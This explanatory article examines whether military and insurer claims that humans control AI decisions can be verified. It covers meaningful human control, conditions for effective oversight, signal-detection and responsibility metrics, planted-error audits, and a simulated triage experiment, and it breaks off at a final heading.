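# Evidence for claims that humans remain in control of AI systems in defence and civilian use

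## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious decisions usually say that a person remains in control of it. Armed forces say this about targeting, insurers about coverage, public agencies about benefits, and AI companies about the software agents they run. The claim matters to the people affected, who want to know that somebody used judgment in their case and whom to hold responsible if the judgment was bad. Whether it is true depends on what happens between a machine's output and a person's decision, which outsiders seldom see. Experiments, test reports, operating logs and court files can each provide some evidence, but only once it is clear what "control" means.

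### Two claims in their makers' words

On 30 April 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were using AI more than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas in the CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether a human would always be in the loop when the military used AI for lethal targeting. Hegseth answered, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). When Rosen pressed him, he said this was "how we operate". The chairman suggested he could simply answer yes, but Hegseth replied that the answer was that the department follows the law. He added that "AI is not making lethal decisions" only after Rosen said that people wanted to know that it would not make them.

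Rosen had asked about "always", and Hegseth answered in the present tense. His answer describes current practice, which needs records to support it, whereas a promise about the future would need a binding rule. Other officials have made both kinds of claim. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department used autonomous capabilities. Good Morning America reported that President Trump told *Time* magazine he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions.

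The civilian claim comes from UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a tool that staff use to suggest what care patients should receive in a nursing facility and after going home. Patients and their heirs have sued, alleging that the insurer relies on the tool to deny rehabilitation. A spokesperson responded that coverage decisions are "only made by medical directors – not by AI", and that the directors apply the coverage criteria of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*). UnitedHealth has also called the tool "a guide".

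Hegseth and UnitedHealth both say who decides and deny that the machine does. Neither says how long the people deciding had, what they could see, or how often they disagreed with the software, so evidence on these points has to come from elsewhere. A short public statement could hardly cover all that, and leaving it out does not make the claim false.

### Where the person stands

Descriptions of human control usually start from a "loop", the cycle from observing a situation to acting on it. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) gives the military example of a remotely operated drone, whose operator may make every decision about targets and force. In a civilian example, a hospital's AI software drafts a report on a scan, and a radiologist must correct and sign it before anyone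 acts on it.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon is one example, if its operator can call off an attack. Once activated, the weapon picks targets from sensor data and a stored description of what to hit, so the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. For a civilian example, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervised self-driving car that can normally complete a whole trip alone. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert and take over when a warning sounds, although the car does not check whether the driver is alert.

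A *decision support system* recommends, ranks or flags, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, identifies possible targets and queues them for commanders to consider. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is also this kind of system.

These labels specify little more than the person's position. The same software can also change category depending on how an organisation uses it. In a hiring system that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use as a case, software scores video interviews, the employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who meet it. The employer would probably call this decision support, but it gets no explanation of the scores, and nobody looks at candidates who fall below the mark, so the only human decision in their rejection is the choice of pass mark.

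### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats, lawyers and campaigners wanted a name for the kind of human involvement that counts. They were worried about a responsibility gap, in which a weapon kills the wrong people and nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody involved could have foreseen or prevented it. Researchers have since applied the term to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Many of them agree that humans should keep control but disagree about what makes it meaningful.

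The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential analysis of the term in 2018. They adapted an older theory of free will and moral responsibility to arrive at two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate.

*Tracking* means that the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human moral reasons. Similarly, a thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with temperature, not with humidity. An evaluator can find out what a decision process tracks by varying the reasons and checking whether the outcome changes with them. Suppose a patient's condition worsens but the forecast length of stay does not change. Regardless of who signs the letter, the process tracks medical need if the reviewer's decision follows the patient's condition, and the forecast if the decision follows that instead.

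*Tracing* means that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of them. That person can then answer for what the system does. Someone who supervises an automated car without understanding traffic rules does not qualify.

Neither condition requires a person to approve what the system does. A system that acts without approval could in principle meet both, if its designers built it around the right reasons and understood what it would do, and having a person approve every step doesn't guarantee that a system meets either. Those who claim control can therefore fairly reply to critics who look only at the last person to press a button that control may lie further back, with a commander who set the limits of a mission or an engineer who set those of the software, but they then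 have to say which person they mean.

The two conditions are still hard to apply as a test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask who the relevant human is in a given case, and how anyone would establish that this person had the right understanding. They also propose a principle that is easier to check, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The Pentagon official who spoke to Lyngaas placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command. Under this principle, the official would also have to show that the operator had enough ability and authority to control the system to match that responsibility.

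### What an overseer needs

A second group of researchers started with the person doing the checking. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and name four conditions under which a human can do it reliably.

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. An observer lacks this, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default.
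- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose job is to pick the strongest candidates may have a poor motive for correcting unfairness in the ranking.

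In their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person who also intends to do the job. They also show how a rule that seems sensible can weaken one of these conditions. Requiring a written justification for each override may make reviewers more careful, but it may also lead them to accept doubtful outputs because accepting requires no report.

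Two years later, a larger group that had met at a 2025 seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, broke the task down further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment and addresses the risk. The paper defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. Sterz and colleagues describe what the overseer must have, whereas this standard concerns results, which an outsider could in principle measure.

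Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight across several roles. A radiologist corrects one report, a developer watches for declining accuracy over months, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. This supports the reply that control may lie further back. But in a hiring case the group worked through, each of two formally designated overseers might leave the problem to the other. The group warns of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

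### Six conditions

These accounts overlap a good deal. Together they give six conditions that must hold for a claim of human control to be true and provable, restated here so that an outsider could look for evidence of each.

1. Authority. The person may stop, change or refuse what the system proposes.
2. Information. The person can see what is needed to judge the output, including relevant facts that the system did not use. Information that arrives late, or lies scattered across several screens, may not count.
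3. Time. The person has long enough to take in the information and act before the output takes effect. A few seconds can be too short to understand a warning, and an override that lasts a split second may be impossible to use at all.
4. Skill at spotting errors. The person can tell a wrong output from a right one under working conditions. This is harder than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias grows more likely as the machine becomes more reliable.
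5. Effect on the outcome. When the person disagrees, something different happens. Authority is a matter of the rules, and this is a matter of fact: a committee may be free to reject a ranking and never do so, or may reject it and find that the organisation goes ahead anyway.
6. A record that proves it afterwards. Someone who was not present can establish, for the case in question, that the other five conditions held. Gaube and colleagues ask organisations to document the reasons for decisions so that auditors can check them.

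The list has no separate entry for self-control or good intentions because outsiders can rarely observe either directly. It covers both under skill and effect, since what can be observed of a bored or unwilling reviewer is that they miss errors or change nothing.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A doctor who has every relevant fact but only thirty seconds to read them is not in control. Tasks differ in how much of each condition they need, but the claim is false if the person has no authority, information, time or skill, or if their decisions have no effect. If only the record is missing, the person may still have been in control, but nobody can show it.

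### What an approval proves

Organisations most often defend the claim by pointing out that a person approved the decision. But two reviewers at an insurer might each approve forty recommendations in a day, one after checking every recommendation against its file and ready to refuse a bad one, the other by clicking through all forty without checking. The log would show forty approvals for each. It could not show which reviewer exercised control, because it doesn't record what they saw, how long they looked, whether they could have caught a mistake, or what a refusal would have changed.

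So an approval establishes, at most, limited authority, because a person permitted to approve may not be permitted to refuse. The log records the approval but not the conditions that would make it meaningful.

The opening claims are much the same. "Humans make decisions" is a statement about authority. UnitedHealth's version goes somewhat further because it names a qualified profession and a published standard. An auditor could check a sample of denials against the Medicare criteria. That would be a useful test of whether the decisions were right, but it would not show whether a director or the software had determined them.

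For the military claim to be true, people must do more than approve targets, and above all they must have enough time to review them. General Michael Kurilla, who formerly led US Central Command, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, according to remarks quoted by Lyngaas. That is about one target every 86 seconds. This figure does not give the time for each decision, since many people share the work and may begin hours ahead. To calculate that time, an investigator would need the number of reviewers and the hours each spent on a target.

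People in an oversight role seem to feel whether they have real power. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These self-reports cannot measure how much control anyone had, but they suggest that appointing an overseer is not enough to make that person feel answerable for the result.

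### No agreed definition

States have argued for more than a decade over whether to write human control of weapons into international law. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but their proposal failed.

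The choice of verb was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. A group of government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews reported that this could still include a binding protocol. Binding rules have wide support outside the consensus procedure. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and a month earlier 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference week, again urged states to preserve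 "meaningful human control". No treaty defines the phrase, and none is likely to before 2028.

Some people leave control undefined on purpose, and they have a serious argument for it. Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness of their own conditions an essential feature, because contexts differ. A factory robot may need a stop button that a worker can hit by reflex, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that admissions staff can disregard the ranking and report the problem. A rule strict enough for admissions, where staff have time to read and reflect, would be useless in the factory. Official rules are similarly general. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. General wording also lasts longer than a technical rule when the technology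 changes quickly.

The objection to the claim is that nobody can test it, because its central term has no fixed meaning. If "appropriate" means whatever a commander or company judges appropriate, no finding about time, information or missed errors could contradict the claim. Senator Mark Kelly raised a version of this objection in an exchange that his office published. When a defence official told him that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict, Kelly answered that this law might not be clear on the matter and asked for a framework on humans in the loop. Lyngaas likewise found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Compliance with the law is therefore weaker evidence of human control than it appears.

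The argument from context is right that a missile crew and an admissions office need different amounts of time and information, but that is no reason to stop asking how much each of them had. An organisation could keep the general wording and still state, before using each system, how long a reviewer will have and what share of errors that reviewer must catch. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, and reasonable people will set the figure differently for a robot arm and an air strike, but once someone has set it, evidence can show whether the organisation met it.

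## How human control can be put into numbers

An organisation that sets a target for the share of errors its reviewers should catch also needs a way to count the errors they do catch. The easiest figure to obtain is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. Anyone with a log of approvals and refusals can calculate it, and some public agencies have such records. But it is a very weak indicator of the quality of the review.

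Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends granting or refusing each claim. Two reviewers, A and B, each check the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 40. A overrides 38 wrong recommendations and 2 correct ones, while B overrides 2 wrong ones and 38 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 38 | 2 |
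| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 48 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2 | 38 |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 948 | 912 |
| Override rate (rejected, out of 1,000) | 4% | 4% |
| Detection rate (wrong ones rejected, out of 50) | 76% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate (correct ones rejected, out of 950) | 0.2% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 14 | 86 |

B corrected 2 errors in 40 overrides, no better than picking 40 files at random, since the software gets 5% of files wrong. The last row assumes that an override turns a grant into a refusal or the reverse. The software alone would have made 50 wrong decisions; A's review reduces that to 14, while B's raises it to 86. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". B fails that test despite disagreeing with the software as often as A does.

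### Telling wrong from right

The detection rate is not enough either, because a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 recommendations would catch all 50 errors. A fair score must weigh the errors caught against the false alarms. Signal detection theory does this for tasks in which a person must pick out something that matters (the signal) from a background that resembles it (the noise), as a radar operator does when looking for aircraft. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, with the machine's errors as the signal. The theory separates reviewers' *sensitivity*, which is how well they tell errors from correct outputs, from their *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error.

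A reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each recommendation. Wrong recommendations usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but not always. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows two bell curves of the same width, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

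Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but an evaluator can calculate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Percentages under 50 give negative values.

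For reviewer A, z(76%) is 0.71 and z(0.21%) is −2.86, so d′ is 0.71 + 2.86, or about 3.6. Both of reviewer B's rates are 4%, so d′ is 0. Reviewer A's sensitivity is very high by the standards of the studies by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer discussed below, which treat 0.6 as low and 3 as high.

A single d′ hides differences between types of error, such as when a reviewer catches every misread date of birth but misses every misapplied rule. Unfairness is even harder to measure because, as Langer and colleagues point out, an evaluator must choose a standard of fairness before counting anything as an error. The method works best for tasks with a checkable answer. For instance, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it in two online experiments on how display design affects people's ability to validate information extracted by an AI system.

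### The threshold for rejecting

Reviewers also have to decide how suspicious a recommendation must seem before they reject it. A's threshold is 2.86 standard deviations above the average for correct recommendations, so A rejects very few of them. If A lowered it to 2 and kept the same sensitivity, A would catch about 47 of the 50 errors instead of 38, but would also reject about 22 correct recommendations instead of 2. Total mistakes would rise from 14 to about 25, but the change would still be worthwhile if letting an error through is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

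The best threshold therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common errors are. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the standard formula, which states the threshold as how many times likelier the evidence must be under one explanation than under the other. In the benefits office, 950 recommendations are correct for every 50 that are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should reject a recommendation only when the evidence is at least 19 times likelier to come from a wrong recommendation than from a correct one. If missing an error is 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation, the threshold falls to 1. A's threshold is about 47, which is rather cautious about rejecting recommendations even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

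Separating the threshold from sensitivity helps an organisation choose a remedy. A reviewer with a low d′ needs better information, more training or more time. A reviewer with a high d′ who still lets errors through may be reluctant to refuse, and more training will do little to change that. Paperwork for each override can cause this reluctance, as can productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the pressures that undermine oversight.

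### Why rare errors are hard to measure

The example assumes that we know which 50 recommendations were wrong. A real log lists the 40 overrides but does not mark the errors among the 960 acceptances, so an auditor has to redo the work to find them. In a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations from each reviewer, the auditor should expect about one missed error from A and five from B. Appeals and complaints reveal some errors with less work, but not those in the claimant's favour or those the claimant never challenged.

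The detection rate is also imprecise when it is based on few errors. By the usual 95% standard, catching 38 errors out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 63% and 86%. If the software made only 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer caught 4 of them, the range would be about 38% to 96%. An auditor needs about 70 known errors to estimate A's rate to within ten percentage points either way. Human review is therefore harder to verify when the software is more accurate, because finding 70 errors means checking about 1,400 recommendations at an error rate of 5%, but 14,000 at 0.5%.

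Reviewers also miss more targets when targets are rare. In image-search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and transport security officers are also affected. In both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

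Part of this is a change of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rarer, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. Some of that is sensible, since the formula above also gives a higher threshold when errors are rare. But eye-tracking studies have found that people also look at fewer objects in each image, so reviewers may miss some errors because they never looked at them.

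Adding reviewers does not always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's image labels mostly reduced both misses and false alarms. Pooling did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target, because in one of the experiments individuals were already missing more than half of the targets at that rate. If three people each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote among them misses about 65%.

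Most of these results are about images such as X-rays, and they may not apply to reviewing benefits files. They are still a good reason to distrust a detection rate from a trial in which half the outputs were wrong, because the same reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors when only one output in twenty is wrong.

### Influence on the decision

Detection rates measure whether reviewers are right. Another approach asks how much difference they make. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known. The machine's part includes the data it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. For a system that only classifies cases and leaves the choice to a person, the formula reduces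 to

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final decision and Y is the machine's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z left over for someone who already knows Y.

Suppose the benefits office's software recommends "grant" and "refuse" equally often, and each reviewer's 40 overrides split evenly between the two. Final decisions are then also half grants and half refusals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The decision matches the recommendation 96 times in 100, so the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −(0.96 × log₂ 0.96) − (0.04 × log₂ 0.04), or about 0.24 bits. Dividing this by H(Z) gives a responsibility score of about 0.24.

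Both reviewers get this score because the calculation does not include which recommendations were wrong, so it measures influence rather than quality. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every claim would score 1, the maximum, while one who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision perfectly.

An experiment in Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper shows that people can have more influence on decisions than they should and make those decisions worse. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green light from a classification system as advice. The task was hard for some students (a sensitivity, or d′, of 1 on their own) and easier for others (2.3), and everyone worked with both a weak system (1) and a strong one (2.3). The students with the hard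 task should have left nearly everything to the strong system, which would have given them a responsibility score of 12%, but they scored 46%. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by following the light alone. In the other three pairings, the scores were closer to the optimum, between 2 percentage points below it and 13 above.

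Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper applies the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who makes the final decision. It assumes that operators are perfectly rational, know how good the machine is and share its designers' priorities. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. The result is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only cancel it, because the model ignores time and gives the operator the same information in both cases. The paper concludes from this that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

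That conclusion is right about the label but relies too heavily on the score. A careful person who works with an excellent machine, and so seldom has reason to disagree, would be expected to score low. A low score may also hide the most important interventions. On the assumptions used for the benefits office, an operator who vetoes one recommendation in 1,000 would score about 0.01, even if that veto saved a hospital. A score near zero over a long period is better treated as a reason to investigate whether the reviewer is idle or has little to correct.

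The score is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the pattern is stable, with no learning or fatigue. A court or inquiry usually has to judge a single decision. Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The other scores how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew at the time.

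In one worked example, a machine raises an alert, and its evidence alone puts the chance of a real problem at 72%. The operator's own observation puts it at 1%. Combining the two gives about 8%, so the operator dismisses the alert, but the problem is real. By this measure the operator supplied 79% of the information, yet the decision is scored as fully reasonable. Separating the operator's contribution from the reasonableness of the decision is useful when assigning blame, but the calculation needs numbers for what the operator saw and for how bad each mistake would have been, and few real case files contain either.

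### Planting known errors

Many of these difficulties come from not knowing which outputs were wrong. Testers can avoid this problem by mixing deliberate errors in with real cases. They might take the file of a claimant who plainly qualifies, attach a recommendation to refuse, and see what the reviewer does. Because they know the right answer and the number of planted errors in advance, they can calculate a detection rate without rechecking every acceptance. The test also checks the tracking condition, because the reviewer's answer shows whether the decision followed the claimant's circumstances or the software.

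Planted errors can also test what happens after the reviewer's decision. Testers can follow a rejected recommendation through the office to see whether the rejection changed anything or a supervisor quietly reinstated the recommendation.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such empirical tests with checklists. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have been told about automation bias. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one without catching any errors. Empirical tests cost more and require people who can design them, and results from one setting may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

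Adding 50 planted errors to the 1,000 recommendations would nearly double the error rate, from 5% to 9.5%. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors. Adding 10 would barely change the rate, but ten results are too few to prove much. Testers can avoid both problems by planting a few errors at a time over many weeks. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers who catch crude fakes may still miss subtle errors. Testers must also withdraw each planted case before it harms anyone. This is fairly easy with a benefits letter, but the requirement rules out using the method in live strikes.

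Planting test cases works better for measuring how often people miss rare targets than for reducing those misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried raised detection. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Research on planted cases as a remedy continues, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as "particularly stubborn".

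### Review time and caseload

Time is easier to measure than judgment, because most software records when a user opens and closes a case. Even without those records, the number of cases and the hours worked set an upper limit on the average review time. A reviewer who clears 1,000 claims in a 40-hour week spends at most 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each, on average. If reading a claim file properly takes at least ten minutes, the reviewer cannot have read all 1,000 properly. Plaintiffs suing the American health insurer Cigna make a similar argument about its doctors' review times.

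The argument needs a defensible minimum reading time, which an investigator could get by timing people who are known to read the whole file. The investigator also has to rule out that colleagues did part of the reading beforehand. Even then, an average below that minimum shows only that not every case was reviewed carefully. The reviewer may have approved 900 seemingly simple claims in seconds each and spent the rest of the week on the other 100, which could be a sensible use of the time if the 900 really were simple.

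A long review time proves much less than a short one. The reviewer may have left the file open while away, or read every page looking for reasons to agree. Wolfe and colleagues also tried forcing people to respond more slowly, but this did not help them find more of the rare targets. Careful review takes time, so too little time can refute the claim, but a reviewer who takes enough time can still miss everything.

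### The measures against the six conditions

Most of the measures provide direct evidence about only one or two of the six conditions. High sensitivity is also indirect evidence about others, because a reviewer could hardly achieve a d′ of 3.6 without enough information and time. A d′ of 0 could mean that the reviewer lacked information, time or skill, but it does not show which. Simulations add questionnaires about how much control people felt they had, which record an impression of these conditions but do not test them.

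| Measure | Authority | Information | Time | Skill at spotting errors | Effect on the outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Shows that refusals occur | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Only if the log includes final decisions | Counts refusals, but not whether they were right |
| Detection and false-alarm rates, with d′ | Shows that refusals occur | Indirect: a high d′ requires enough of it | Indirect: a high d′ requires enough of it | Direct | No evidence unless someone follows the case | Needs an independent check of the right answers |
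| Threshold for rejecting | Indirect: a very high one may reflect pressure not to refuse | No evidence | No evidence | Separates reluctance from inability | No evidence | Needs the same check as d′ |
| Responsibility score | Above zero, shows that decisions depart from the machine's | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Direct, but counts harmful influence too | An average that cannot settle a single case |
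| Single-case measures | Assume that the person made the final choice | Direct, if the file shows what the person knew | No evidence | Score whether the choice was reasonable, not whether it was correct | Assume that the person's choice took effect | Need a detailed reconstruction of the case |
| Planted errors | Direct, if refusals go through the normal channels | Indirect, as with d′ | Indirect, as with d′ | Direct, for errors like those planted | Direct, if testers follow the refusal to the final decision | Strong for the test period, weaker for other cases |
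| Review time and caseload | No evidence | No evidence | Can disprove that there was enough, but not prove that the reviewer used it | No evidence | No evidence | Time stamps can cover each case |

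## Simulations that measure control directly

With detection rates and review times, an evaluator has to infer how much control the person doing the checking had. Some researchers have tried to measure control more directly by simulating a task and varying how much of it a machine takes over. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, splits control into three parts and reports an attempt to measure each in a simulated hospital during a pandemic.

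- Subjective control: the person feels in control of what the human and the machine do together. The researchers measured this with questionnaires.
- Normative control: the decisions follow rules set by an outside authority, such as medical guidelines or a military force's rules of engagement. The researchers compared each decision with an expert's reading of the guidelines.
- Moral control: the decisions follow the person's own values. This matters most where guidelines run out. A rule that favours younger and fitter patients, for instance, does not settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one.

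### A hospital with three intensive-care beds

The experiment took place in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon run out of beds. Twenty-one volunteers aged 19 to 47 played a doctor deciding where to send infected patients. All had higher education, and none worked in or studied medicine. The simulated hospital had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and patients without a bed had to be treated at home. In each round, sixteen patients arrived in quick succession, and a seriously ill patient could die while waiting. Each patient had a card listing symptom severity, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession.

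Participants played the first round alone. They then played three more in random order, each with a software agent in a different role.

- Advice: the agent showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a destination, and the participant decided. The researchers warned that the advice might contain errors.
- Sharing: the participant gave some patients to the agent and handled the rest. The agent handed back patients whose scores were too close to separate, and alerted the participant when a lack of beds forced it to give someone less care.
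- Delegation: the agent handled all sixteen patients on instructions given beforehand. The researchers call this "supervised autonomy", but participants had no opportunity to influence the decisions once the round began.

The instructions came from a short questionnaire after the solo round. Participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, and in which direction. The agent then gave each patient one to three points for severity, and added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four social factors. Patients with at least three points got an intensive-care bed, and those with at least two got a ward bed, if one was free. If a participant favoured older people, women, married people and care workers, the agent would score two patients with moderate symptoms and low fitness differently. A single 28-year-old male librarian would get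 1.2 points and be sent home, while a married 62-year-old female nurse would get 2.6 points and a ward bed.

### Results for each measure

| Measure | Result across the four rounds |
|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No significant difference |
| Contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | Average of 3.1, with no significant difference |
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | 54% overall; highest with sharing, then advice; lower with delegation and alone |
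| Match with the participant's own values, from −1 to +1 | Alone −0.02, advice 0.12, sharing −0.22, delegation −0.14; no significant difference |
| Moral load, or how heavily the choices weighed on participants | Lower with delegation than in any other round |
| Simulated patients who survived | Most with advice and sharing |

Of the three kinds of control, only the normative kind differed measurably between designs. Van den Bosch and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their subjective measures were sensitive enough to detect differences, and that participants could exercise more control with advice or sharing. Their conclusion about the subjective measures relies on answers to other questions, in which participants found delegation less likeable, less believable and less of a moral burden. Those answers are useful evidence of what delegation feels like, but they don't measure control,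 because a person can dislike a task and find it implausible while being fully in control of it.

The researchers accept that the moral measure failed. They suspect that a few abstract questions about age or marital status did not capture what participants really valued. The delegation round suggests that the scoring was also flawed. In that round, the agent applied each participant's stated values to every patient. Even though the agent's formula gave more weight to symptoms, a working measure should have produced a positive score, but the score was slightly negative.

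### Following the guidelines without being in control

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a weak measure of control, because a system may comply by coincidence while nobody controls it. Their results give a stronger reason for caution, since compliance was lowest when participants worked without a machine, although the difference from delegation was not significant. Participants made every decision themselves in that solo round, yet by this measure they had the least control. Inexperience may explain some of the low compliance, because everyone played the solo round first and had not practised triage before it. But people can make poor decisions through inexperience and still be in full control.

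The problem is reversed in the delegation round. The researchers attribute the lower compliance to the lack of human influence, but it also depended on how closely the agent's formula matched the expert's reading of the guidelines. A closer match would have raised compliance without giving participants any more control.

The expert's answers were an imperfect benchmark. One ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged 64 patient cards one by one, without knowing how many beds were free. If the nurse considered intensive care the only acceptable choice for a patient, a participant who found the unit full could not match that answer. A participant who deliberately kept the last intensive-care bed for a sicker patient would also lose marks, though this may have been the best use of judgment in the exercise. The researchers think some participants did this but could not confirm it from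 their data. The 54% is hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest achievable score.

A better test would change the instructions and check whether the decisions change too. Researchers could give all participants the same patients and the same agent, but tell half to give priority to health workers and the other half to ignore profession. If health workers fared equally well in both groups, the participants had no control over that part of the process, even if the results closely matched one set of guidelines. This would test the tracking condition without requiring agreement on the right answer for each patient.

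### Feeling in control

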